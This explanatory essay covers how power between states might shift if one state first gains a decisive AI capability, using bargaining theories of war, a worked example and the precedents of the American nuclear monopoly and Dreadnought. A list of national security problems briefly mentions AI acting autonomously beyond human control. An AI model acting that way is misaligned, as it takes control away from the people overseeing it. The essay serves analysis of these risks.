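# If One State Gains a Decisive AI Capability First: How Power Could Shift Smoothly or Violently

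## What is a decisive AI capability, and what would it change between states?

A decisive artificial intelligence (AI) capability is one strong enough to change the balance of power between states before the holder's rivals can match it. Suppose one state's AI systems can do the work of several million researchers and its main rival's cannot. The state ahead, the leader, can put that labour into drone design, code-breaking, new materials or the next generation of AI. The state behind, the follower, still has its army, its factories and perhaps its nuclear weapons, but it no longer knows how long they will matter as much as they do now. Whether any state will ever hold such a lead is disputed.

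In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser who learns that 50 million people have appeared in one country, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten cognitive actions for every one that anybody else takes. The "people" are copies of an AI model running in a data centre. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei raised the number to 100 million and assigned 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. A state three years behind might then face the leader as medieval swordsmen would face Second World War Marines. Amodei has a stake in this picture, because he runs a company that hopes to build such systems and wants democracies to have them first. By his own definition, the models also have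 no bodies and may have to wait for physical processes that faster thinking does not speed up.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, though writers disagree about which humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set the bar at the most competent people. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), set it at a well-educated adult and borrow the tests that psychologists use on people. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) found that most definitions include performance at or above human level on a general range of tasks that matter, with some autonomy. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects humans as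 the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general either, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

Whether AGI already exists depends on the definition. Some writers hold that it does exist. The systems tested in 2025 fell short of the well-educated-adult standard, which requires parity across the whole range of abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that they combined strong knowledge with serious weaknesses such as poor long-term memory. That result is little evidence about the models of late 2026. The label matters less for the balance of power than it may seem, because a system could fail a memory test and still find holes in a rival's software faster than the rival can close them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company OpenAI, uses the term "spiky AI" for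 systems that are extraordinary in a few areas and unremarkable in others.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid run of AI progress driven by AI systems improving AI. The systems help design better algorithms, chips and methods of mass-producing chips, and the improved systems then do the same work better. Whether an explosion occurs depends on how the gain from each round compares with the difficulty of the next. If the first generation takes a year to build its successor and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations will arrive within two years. If new ideas get harder to find as fast as the systems get better at finding them, the interval stays at a year and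 no explosion occurs. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement, production and everyday practice.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has one when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that advocates of an AI race mean something equivalent even when they use milder words. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a newer definition from forthcoming work by Coates, under which an actor need not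 rule the world but must be able to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how believers expect a lead in AI to produce such an advantage. In their view, the leader acquires weapons that overwhelm even a nuclear-armed rival, and past a certain point it can maintain or widen its lead permanently. Coates thinks this outcome is unlikely, because the leader would first have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

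A capability can upset the balance of power and still fall well short of Bostrom's standard. Mateusz describes two such cases: a leading state that bargains from a much stronger position but must still compromise, and one that is sure of winning a war eventually, but with heavy losses. A self-reinforcing economic lead might also upset the balance without meeting the standard.

### From the best model to power, and from power to influence

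"Winning" at AI can mean having the best model, turning it into wealth and weapons, or getting other states to do what the leader wants. These are often treated as one achievement, but a state can have the best model and fail to turn it into wealth and weapons, or do both and still not get its way with other states.

In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues estimated that the United States had more than five million specialised AI chips, enough to produce in a day several times the text of every book ever written. That output had not yet changed the foundations of national power, perhaps because the models were not capable enough, or perhaps because institutions had not learned to use them, much as early factories used electricity only to replace a central source of mechanical power. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, favoured the second explanation in an interview for the study,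 saying that a feast does no good to someone whose "jaw is wired shut". Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, drew a similar lesson from military history in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He said that the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first to the breakthrough.

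That history comes from technologies that people had to learn to operate. An AI system that works on an assignment for weeks, as Amodei envisages, might require its users to adjust less than a steam engine or a tank did, and could help redesign the organisation around itself. It would still need factories, test ranges, a budget and a general willing to trust it.

AI can also change which resources make a state powerful. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns against picturing AI as simply making existing aircraft and businesses 10 percent better. Railways favoured states rich in the raw materials for steel, and industrialisation more broadly raised the value of some resources and lowered that of others. AI may raise the value of computing capacity, or of data, which authoritarian governments already gather about their own populations. A state that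 looks strong by the old measures could therefore have accumulated the wrong resources.

Influence is harder still. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to install or preserve the governments it wanted. The essay adds North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. The island is weak evidence because the outside world has little to gain there and has not tried very hard, as the essay partly concedes. The wars are better evidence, but they concern the most ambitious aim, remaking another country's politics. A leading state that wanted only a concession on a disputed border or a trade rule would need much less. How much influence a lead gives a state therefore depends on what it asks for and how much the other side cares about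 refusing.

### Gradual and abrupt shifts

A power transition occurs when one state overtakes another as the strongest, usually because its economy has grown faster for a long time. An AI lead could work this way, adding a little growth each year and somewhat better weapons each decade. It could also concentrate capability in a single actor abruptly, over months or a few years, while everyone else's capabilities stay roughly the same.

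A large change can be slow. CSET notes that industrialisation is called a revolution because of the magnitude of the change, which came in waves over decades. The AI researcher Paul Christiano emphasised speed in an online discussion of Bostrom's book, which Katja Grace opened with *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless the change was rapid. In his example, a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He was more worried that the resources that matter might suddenly change, so that a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might find itself with 90 percent, though he thought this not very likely. But a superpower begins with a far larger share than any company, so a much smaller jump might be decisive.

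The pace of improvement also changes the follower's incentives. Pruet and colleagues model two states. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, while the follower cannot catch up and must either wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If capability improves gradually as resources grow, the follower loses by attacking and can live with the results of waiting. If capability jumps at some threshold, waiting may leave the follower worse off than fighting, since the leader could break its promises once it is far stronger. The model is very simple, and it assumes the follower knows whether capability will improve gradually or jump, which in practice it would have to guess.

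A smooth shift of power is one in which no major war breaks out, no state submits under coercion, and other states have time to adjust. A shift without war would still not be smooth if the follower surrendered its independence overnight because it saw no hope of resisting. A gradual shift is not necessarily smooth either, because two states can move slowly toward war over thirty years.

Adjusting means building comparable systems, finding allies, striking bargains or rearranging one's defences, and some of these take decades. Pruet and colleagues give the example of undersea sensing, the technology for finding submarines. If AI made it advance ten times faster from 2030, it would make a century of ordinary progress by 2040, before the United States had deployed the last of the twelve Columbia-class missile submarines it now plans.

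The possible dangers of AGI extend beyond the balance between states. Mitre, drawing on a paper written with a RAND colleague, Joel Predd, sorted them into five national security problems:

1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give its first holder a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot reply in kind. (*A shift of power between states.*)
2. Systemic shifts: as militaries adopt AGI at scale, it might change the terms on which they compete, for instance between forces that hide and forces that seek. (*A shift of power between states.*)
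3. Empowered non-experts: AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
4. Artificial entities: AGI might act with enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right, possibly beyond human control.
5. Instability: the race for AGI might itself bring on a conflict, especially if states misjudge one another's progress.

Wonder weapons would shift power abruptly, whereas systemic shifts would happen through the adoption of AGI and probably take longer. Instability could lead to war even if AGI never altered the balance of power, because it arises from the contest between states and from what each side believes about that contest.

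### The contenders in late 2026

The two main contenders are the United States and China. Adam Segal calls the AI world bipolar in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea are middle powers that hope to secure part of the supply chain, such as chips or energy, or to gain by spreading AI through their economies. The two leading states may not want the same thing. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

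Private companies build the systems. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation, and contrasts more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet all relied on public money and research. A government may therefore not fully control its country's lead in AI. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk while Anthropic's model was supporting American military operations in Iran. China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to move technologies such as AI quickly from civilian firms to the armed forces.

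The gap between company and government may matter less in relations between states than it does at home. Governments can buy AI they did not build, and the US Defense Department has already awarded AI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to four American firms. Rivals may also not distinguish between the two. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts responded to AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that played the board game Go at a superhuman level. The analysts treated the private firm's achievement as an extension of American state power.

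## Why can a shift in power lead to war?

The claim that uneven growth between states causes war goes back at least to the historian Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC on the growth of Athenian power and the alarm this caused in Sparta. Modern political scientists have kept the claim but disagree about which side attacks and when. Others have used bargaining models to ask why the two sides do not settle without a war, given that both can see the balance of power changing. Their answer depends on how fast power shifts, so it matters a good deal for AI.

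### Who attacks, and when

In the political scientist A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory, the strongest state sits at the top of an international hierarchy whose rules suit it and its friends. Other states climb as their populations grow, their economies industrialise and their governments get better at using both. Wars are most likely, longest and most severe when a challenger comes close to the strongest state in power and dislikes the existing order. A satisfied challenger has little to fight for, and a dissatisfied one that is far weaker would lose. Organski therefore considered an even balance of power more dangerous than a lopsided one, contrary to the older view that equal powers deter each other.

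*The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin, 1988) puts more weight on the international order itself. The division of territory, the rules of trade and the ranking of states by prestige reflect the distribution of power at the time they took shape. States then gain power at different rates while the order changes little, until a minor crisis can set off a war over who leads. New technology often widens this mismatch by changing what makes a state powerful. Sparta's strength rested on farming and land armies. When ships and commerce came to matter more, it could not develop them as Athens had without endangering a society built on slave labour. Athenian power may have peaked before the Peloponnesian War began, but the Spartans acted on the belief that it was still growing.

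Gilpin admitted that his theory could not predict who would start a war caused by a shift in power, when it would come or who would gain from it. The war between Athens and Sparta, for example, exhausted both and opened the way for Macedonia.

Copeland (2000), in *The Origins of Major War*, argues that the attacker is the dominant state that expects to decline. Its choice depends on how far ahead it is now, how far it would fall if it did nothing drastic, and how likely that fall is. It also weighs whether a hard line could stop the decline or might cause an unintended war, and whether the rising state would attack later if left alone. Two states with identical forces could therefore choose differently if one expects a slight decline and the other a collapse.

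Suppose a challenger has 70 percent of the dominant state's power and will have 130 percent in fifteen years. Organski would expect the risk of war to be greatest around the middle of that period, when the two are equal, and would expect the challenger to start it. Copeland would expect the danger earlier, with the dominant state attacking while it is still ahead. Gilpin would expect the pressure for war to build throughout, but would not predict which state would start one. Copeland explains the timing more easily. A challenger that is still gaining would do better to wait until it is well ahead, so Organski needs another reason for it to attack at parity, such as impatience or fear that the dominant state will strike first.

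These arguments are hard to test against history. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that they concern what leaders expect, while most data record only the power that states turned out to have. A successful attack on a rising state also prevents the rise that the attacker feared, so that rise never appears in the data.

### Why the two sides do not settle

War is expensive, so it is puzzling that states fight instead of settling. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 in the fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.4 to each, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.4. The same should hold when power is shifting, because a rising state does not want a war while it is still weak and so has good reason to offer its rival concessions.

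*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that two obstacles can keep even rational leaders from reaching a peaceful bargain. One is private information. Each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to bluff about them. The other is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer to war fails because the side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep it.

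The rising state might promise today never to ask for more than half of the disputed territory. Once it is stronger, it can ask for nine tenths, and the declining state will have to agree or fight a war it will probably lose. No court or police force can make the rising state keep its promise. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* notes that both sides would like such a guarantee but know it will be worthless once the rising state is the stronger one. The declining state therefore compares a war now with the peace it will have to accept later, and it may choose the war.

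This can happen even when the rising state is neither greedy nor deceitful and each side understands the other's aims and strength perfectly. In Fearon's account, the declining state does not have to fear an attack either, whereas Copeland counts the chance of a later attack among the things it weighs. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would press Austria in the Balkans, which Russia could have done without invading anyone. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself. He also sees a matching problem for the declining state, which cannot bind itself to fight later rather than give in. If it could, the rising state would gain no leverage from its growth, and neither side would need to fight now.

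A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and pre-emptively when it thinks the rival is about to attack. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same logic lies behind both. A rising state can offer its rival everything the two are dividing today, but for later periods it can credibly promise only what it could not take by force once it is strong. If all this is worth less to the declining state than a war today, the declining state fights. In Powell's model, war comes when the shift in power within one period is larger than the combined losses the two sides would avoid by not fighting.

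Pre-emptive war can result from a shift in power because a state that waits gives the other side the chance to strike first, and so loses power. If striking first raises either state's chance of winning from 40 to 60 percent, a peaceful division will hold only if war would destroy at least a sixth of what is in dispute. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason in quite this way. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which leaves less room for error in a crisis.

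Powell applied the same test to bargains over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights. A state might willingly make a concession, but not one that would leave it unable to refuse the next demand. Powell found that such bargaining leads to war only when a single concession causes a large shift in the balance of power. A deal that left one state dependent on its rival for advanced AI chips could be such a concession.

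### A worked example

A small numerical version of Fearon's model illustrates the argument. Each year two states divide a stake worth 1. They value a share 0.9 times as much for each year they must wait for it, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The winner of a war takes the entire stake every year from then on. Fighting subtracts c, in the same units, from the declining state's total. The rising state would have a 0.5 chance of winning a war fought this year and a 0.9 chance from next year onwards.

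If the declining state attacks now, it has an even chance of a prize worth 10, so war is worth 5 − c. If it waits, it can get at most 1 this year, because the rising state cannot concede more than the whole stake. Next year its chance of winning will be only 0.1, and war will be worth 0.1 × 10 − c, or 1 − c. The rising state will then demand everything above that amount. If 1 − c is negative, it will take the lot, since the declining state would rather have nothing than fight. The declining state therefore attacks now when

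5 − c > 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 1 − c).

If war costs less than 1, the right-hand side equals 1.9 − 0.9c, and the condition reduces to 3.1 > 0.1c, which always holds. If war costs 1 or more, the right-hand side is simply 1, and the condition becomes c < 4. So the declining state attacks whenever war would cost it less than 4, which is four years' worth of the entire stake. The rising state offers everything it has to offer this year and still gets a war. (Fearon's general formula would put the threshold at 31, because it lets the rising state's later demand exceed the whole stake.)

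Suppose instead that the same rise takes eight years, in steps of 0.05. War this year is still worth 5 − c to the declining state. Its chance of winning next year will be 0.45, so its position then will be worth at least 4.5 − c. Waiting can therefore bring it 1 + 0.9 × (4.5 − c), or 5.05 − 0.9c, which is more than 5 − c whatever the cost of war. The advantage of waiting grows at later steps, because the declining state has less to win by fighting as its chances fall, so none of the steps leads to war.

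This peace depends on large concessions. If war would inflict losses of 0.5 on the declining state, the rising state must leave it 0.90 of the stake in the first year and slightly less each year, down to 0.55 in the eighth. After that, it need leave only 0.05. If the rising state insisted on an even split in the first year, the declining state would attack. The declining state ends up with almost nothing whether the rise is slow or fast, but a slow rise allows time to compensate it along the way.

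Whether a shift in power leads to war depends on the losses war would cause as well as the speed of the shift. The leap from 0.5 to 0.9 in one year leads to war if those losses are 3 and to peace if they are 5. Even in the peaceful case the shift is not smooth, because the declining state loses everything from the second year on and submits only because fighting would be worse. Anything that reduces the losses from an attack, such as a way to cripple a rival with few deaths, makes war more likely.

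The more the states care about the future, the smaller a step must be to be safe. If a benefit next year is worth 0.95 of the same benefit this year, the whole stream is worth 20, a single year's concession is a smaller part of it, and even the first step of 0.05 leads to war when war costs less than 9. The result is similar in Powell's version, in which fighting permanently destroys a fixed share of the stake. Among very patient states, a leap of 0.4 leads to war unless fighting would destroy at least about 29 percent of the stake, and a step of 0.05 leads to war unless it would destroy at least about 5 percent. Negotiating every month instead of every year would make each step smaller but help little, because a month's concession is worth only about a twelfth as much as a year's.

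The threshold of 4 depends on the assumption that the rising state makes the demands and keeps everything the two save by not fighting. If the declining state made the offers instead, and war cost both sides the same, it would attack only when war cost less than about 1.6. The example also assumes that each state knows the other's strength, judges a gamble by its average result and acts as a single person. Powell shows that without the last assumption, a ruling faction that expects victory to keep it in office may choose a war that leaves its country worse off. He also notes that many such models leave out the cost of staying armed. A state that must spend heavily every year to deter its rival may decide that one war would cost less than deterring it indefinitely. An open-ended AI race could present states with that choice even if neither was gaining on the other.

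### Shifts that are hard to see

In the example, the rise simply happens, as economic growth does. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. They find that peace prevails if the rival can see the investment. The rival can then credibly threaten a preventive attack, which deters the state from attempting a rise like the one from 0.5 to 0.9.

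War becomes more likely when a state can invest in a new capability secretly and reveal it only once it is in place. Its rival knows this and may attack on suspicion, without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. Some of these attacks will be mistakes. The best-known case is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, which found no active programme to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

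The temptation to attack preventively grows with the size of the shift. Suppose the rival would lose 1 unit by attacking, and the attack would certainly stop any programme that exists. If the rival would lose 2 units from a successful programme, attacking is worthwhile once it thinks the programme is at least 50 percent likely to exist. If it would lose 10 units, the threshold falls to 10 percent. At that level of suspicion, nine in ten attacks would hit a state that was building nothing. A larger shift also makes secret building more attractive, because the state gains more if it isn't caught, and makes the rival quicker to suspect it.

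States seem likely to misjudge each other's AI capabilities. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. A satellite can photograph a data centre but not the algorithm running inside it. They add that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already got into its systems, so both sides could expect to do well in a war.

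The idea that governments choose rapid shifts in power also fits AI poorly. A government decides whether to build a nuclear weapon, but AI companies have commercial reasons to keep developing the technology, and the same model that writes software for a bank might find weaknesses in a rival's weapons. The threat of a preventive attack can deter only a government that can stop the work and show that it has stopped. If it cannot, the shift is closer to the kind Fearon describes, which happens whether or not anyone in power wants it, and being able to observe it does not help much. Powell makes a related point about the late 1930s, when Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of Hitler's aims. Knowing more about a rival removes one cause of war but does not solve the commitment problem.

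### How well the theories fit an AI lead

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (preprint, August 2026) argues that Organski's theory suits AI well. The theory treats power as the product of population, economic output and political capacity, and AI affects all three rather than being just another weapon. If a data centre can do the work of millions of people, a state can in effect enlarge its workforce by buying chips. Political capacity, a government's ability to draw on its country's resources, has always been the most changeable of the three, so the theory was never only about slow population growth.

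Power transition theory may not cover a shift that takes months. Organski's danger zone is the period when the two states are roughly equal in power. If that means the challenger has between 80 and 120 percent of its rival's power, a challenger that gains 3 percent a year on its rival takes about fourteen years to cross the zone. If AI lets it gain 30 percent a year, it crosses in about a year and a half, and after a sudden breakthrough it might cross too quickly for anyone to notice. Taken literally, the theory would then imply that a very fast shift is fairly safe, because the dangerous period is so short. But the commitment problem implies that a fast shift is the most dangerous kind, because the rising state has so little time to compensate its rival.

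For a shift over months, Fearon's and Powell's models are more useful than Organski's, because speed plays a role in their models that it does not play in his. Organski's emphasis on satisfaction is still useful, because a follower that is content with the existing order has less to fear from a leader that will soon be able to dictate it.

The theories also diverge if the AI leader is already the strongest state. If the United States gained a decisive capability first, it would pull further ahead and no power transition would occur, so Organski would expect peace. Gilpin, too, regards a system with an unchallenged leader as stable. Copeland usually expects the attacker to be a dominant state in decline, and the United States would not be declining. Fearon's argument, however, applies to a declining state of any rank. A state that fell behind the United States would be in decline, and it might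 want to attack before it became weaker still.

Whether it would act depends on what it could win. The table applies the worked example's rules to different starting points, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Rising state's chance of winning now | Its chance next year | The declining state attacks if war costs it less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | never attacks |

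In the top row, the state that is stronger today is about to lose its lead, as Copeland describes, and it will fight even a very damaging war to prevent that. The United States might be in this position if China made the breakthrough. In the bottom row, the follower has one chance in ten of winning a prize worth 10, so a war is worth at most 1 to it. The leader can match that by conceding the whole stake for a single year. A follower that is already far behind is less likely to start a war over an AI lead than one that is nearly level. But these are the odds of winning an all-out war, and a follower that wanted only to wreck a data centre might have a much better chance of succeeding.

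Before either state has the capability, the two may not know which of them is declining. Suppose each has an even chance of being the one that leaps to 0.9. They will share a stream worth 10, so peace is worth 5 to each on average. War is worth 5 − c, so neither attacks. A state gains a motive to attack when it learns that it is losing, and the motive lasts until the other side's capability is ready for use. That interval could be short, and a government might spend much of it debating whether its intelligence is right. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War*, a forum post that applies Fearon's two mechanisms to superintelligence, also places the danger before one state succeeds, and describes the commitment problem as the more serious of the two. The post calls the resulting war pre-emptive, but a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later is preventive.

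*Hedging for Better Bets* gives a reason to think that even a large shift in power need not lead to war. Fearon assumes that the two states want the same thing and that one can have more of it only if the other has less. In this paper's model, the declining state does not know whether their interests conflict, and it can respond with limited containment, well short of war. This option gives a hostile rising state less reason to pretend to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. That evidence is enough to keep the declining state from attacking even when the shift is large. In the model, preventive war is rational only if the declining state knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own.

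That is a real objection to the bleaker readings of Fearon, since the United States and China do not disagree about everything. But other states need time to learn a rising state's intentions from its behavior. A state that rises over ten years has many chances to cooperate or not, while one that rises over six months has only one or two. If it had hostile plans, it could easily behave well until the six months were over.

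## What did earlier technological leads give the states that held them?

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons. This is the nearest precedent for the lead some people expect from AI, since it arrived suddenly and gave one state something no other had. Britain held two earlier leads that turned out differently. Its steam gunboats gave it control of China's rivers in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, and in 1906 its new battleship, HMS *Dreadnought*, outclassed every other battleship afloat, including Britain's older ones.

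### The American nuclear monopoly

For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. The table compares the official figures, from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*, with the higher count in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* for the same years.

| Year | Warheads (official) | Total yield in megatons | Warheads (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
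| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

In both series, most of the bombs were added after 1947. Few people in the American government knew the totals at the time, and the public did not learn them until 1993.

Using the bombs would have been slow. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of Soviet conduct during the monopoly, only about 30 to 35 American bombers could carry them until mid-1948, and these needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. Together, the assembly teams could ready two a day, so preparing the whole 1948 stockpile would have taken almost a month. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year and ordered a simulated attack, no crew hit its target, and crews typically missed by nearly two miles.

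The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, and the Western powers could muster about ten against it in Europe. American planners thought it might overrun the Continent in six months. They intended to withdraw, bomb Soviet industry and raise an army to retake the lost territory, and did not expect the bombing to win the war by itself.

Soviet leaders still feared the bomb. Andrei Gromyko, later the foreign minister, recalled that the General Staff worried about what ten or fifteen bombs could do to the main Soviet cities. Stalin dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan when President Truman refused it, withdrew his troops from Iran in May 1946 and let a demand for control of the Turkish Straits lapse. But in June 1948 he cut the land routes to West Berlin, hoping to stop the Western powers from creating a West German state. Even then, his forces left the air corridors open, did not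 jam the radars that guided the Western airlift, and kept working with Western officials at the centre that managed flights into the city. He lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having prevented the new state's creation.

The study attributes this restraint partly to the monopoly, but concedes there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin, and they had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after the last one. The one American attempt at a nuclear signal, sending sixty B-29 bombers to Britain in July 1948, had no visible effect. These aircraft could not carry nuclear weapons, and the Soviet government probably knew it.

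The American nuclear monopoly was much less useful for getting concessions from the Soviet Union. The Soviets tightened their control of Eastern Europe throughout these years, and Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that Secretary of State James Byrnes began as a hawk but turned to cooperation in late 1945, after he found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. An American president might well have used the bomb to save Western Europe, and Stalin had to allow for that, but it was much harder to believe that one would use it over the government of Poland. The historian David Holloway thinks the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because its leaders did not want to look intimidated.

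### Preventive war and the Baruch Plan

The United States' atomic monopoly could not last, so it was in the position of a declining state. Some prominent people wanted it to fight while it was still ahead, including, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay. George Eliot, a leading military analyst, proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept international control of atomic energy or have its atomic facilities bombed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell for a time denied having held such views, but Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that he did publicly support a form of preventive war. According to Gentile, the idea also influenced military planning, although leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans liked to think that their country never struck first.

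The government did not act on it, partly because the public wanted the troops home. Many officials thought that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union, and many thought they had plenty of time, since one war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The United States also did not know where most of the Soviet atomic sites were and had too few bombs to hit them all. An attack would probably have started a general war in which the Red Army occupied Western Europe for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe crudely estimate that the war would have killed millions of Soviets, hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions of people among America's allies, and tens of thousands of Americans in combat.

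With so many obstacles, it is hard to know how much principle influenced the decision not to attack. A government with 500 bombs and a good map of Soviet laboratories might have decided differently, so the case is only weak evidence that a leading state will hold back when an attack would be easy. Talk of preventive war grew louder in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. Time's *Background For War* describes how Navy Secretary Francis Matthews urged the country to consider "a war of aggression for peace", and how an Air Force general lost his post for volunteering to carry out an attack.

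The United States also considered giving up its atomic monopoly. In March 1946 a group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up the Acheson-Lilienthal Plan. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that no state would have a great advantage if the scheme collapsed. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the proposal at the United Nations, made its terms tougher. The Baruch Plan of June 1946 left mining and refining to private companies, promised swift punishment for violators and denied the permanent members of the Security Council a veto over the punishment. It also called for a survey of Soviet resources at the start and let the United States keep its bombs until the last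 stage.

The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which every state would destroy its atomic weapons within three months and the veto would remain. Neither side would go first. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium deposits, before the United States decided whether to go on playing. The veto mattered little, because the only way to punish a state that broke the treaty was to threaten war, and the other states could do that without the Security Council's permission.

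In December 1946 ten countries voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed Soviet targets, at a time when some American generals wanted to bomb Soviet laboratories. Many American officials expected to stay ahead in any arms race, and Stalin had been determined to have his own bomb since August 1945.

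### How the monopoly ended

After Hiroshima, Stalin told his scientists that "the balance has been broken" and ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, although his country was still in ruins. One historian estimates that it cost more than the American programme, the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team on that project, passed what he learned there to the Soviets. The US government also helped unintentionally when it published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had made the bomb, in August 1945. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Soviet readers noticed that the second edition left out the first edition's mention of an unexpected "poisoning" in the reactors at Hanford.

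American officials were slow to see that the Soviet Union could soon build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought it lacked the necessary precision industry and high-grade uranium. A Washington joke held that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science policymakers, were much closer when they warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

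Stolen secrets probably saved the Soviet nuclear programme a year or two, but they would have been of little use without the Soviets' own crash effort. A state that steals an AI model will likewise need enough computing capacity to run it, though running a stolen model should be much easier than building a reactor from a stolen description.

According to the Department of Energy, the American nuclear stockpile grew from 170 warheads in 1949 to 841 in 1952. The arsenal was small and hard to deliver during the American monopoly and became large only after the monopoly ended. A state that leads in AI could have the same problem if its rival catches up before the leader can use its models in weapons and production.

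Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that once a state can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, it gains little from more warheads, while there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. The second state to acquire the bomb therefore removed much of its disadvantage by doing so, but a follower that reaches the level of AI the leader had a year earlier may still be almost as disadvantaged as before.

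### HMS *Dreadnought*

The Royal Navy completed *Dreadnought* in December 1906 after little more than a year's work. It carried ten heavy guns, while earlier battleships usually carried four, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster. For years, Britain had kept more battleships than the next two naval powers combined, but naval planners now counted dreadnoughts, and Britain had only one. Germany could not have matched several dozen older British battleships in any reasonable time, but it could hope to compete in building dreadnoughts.

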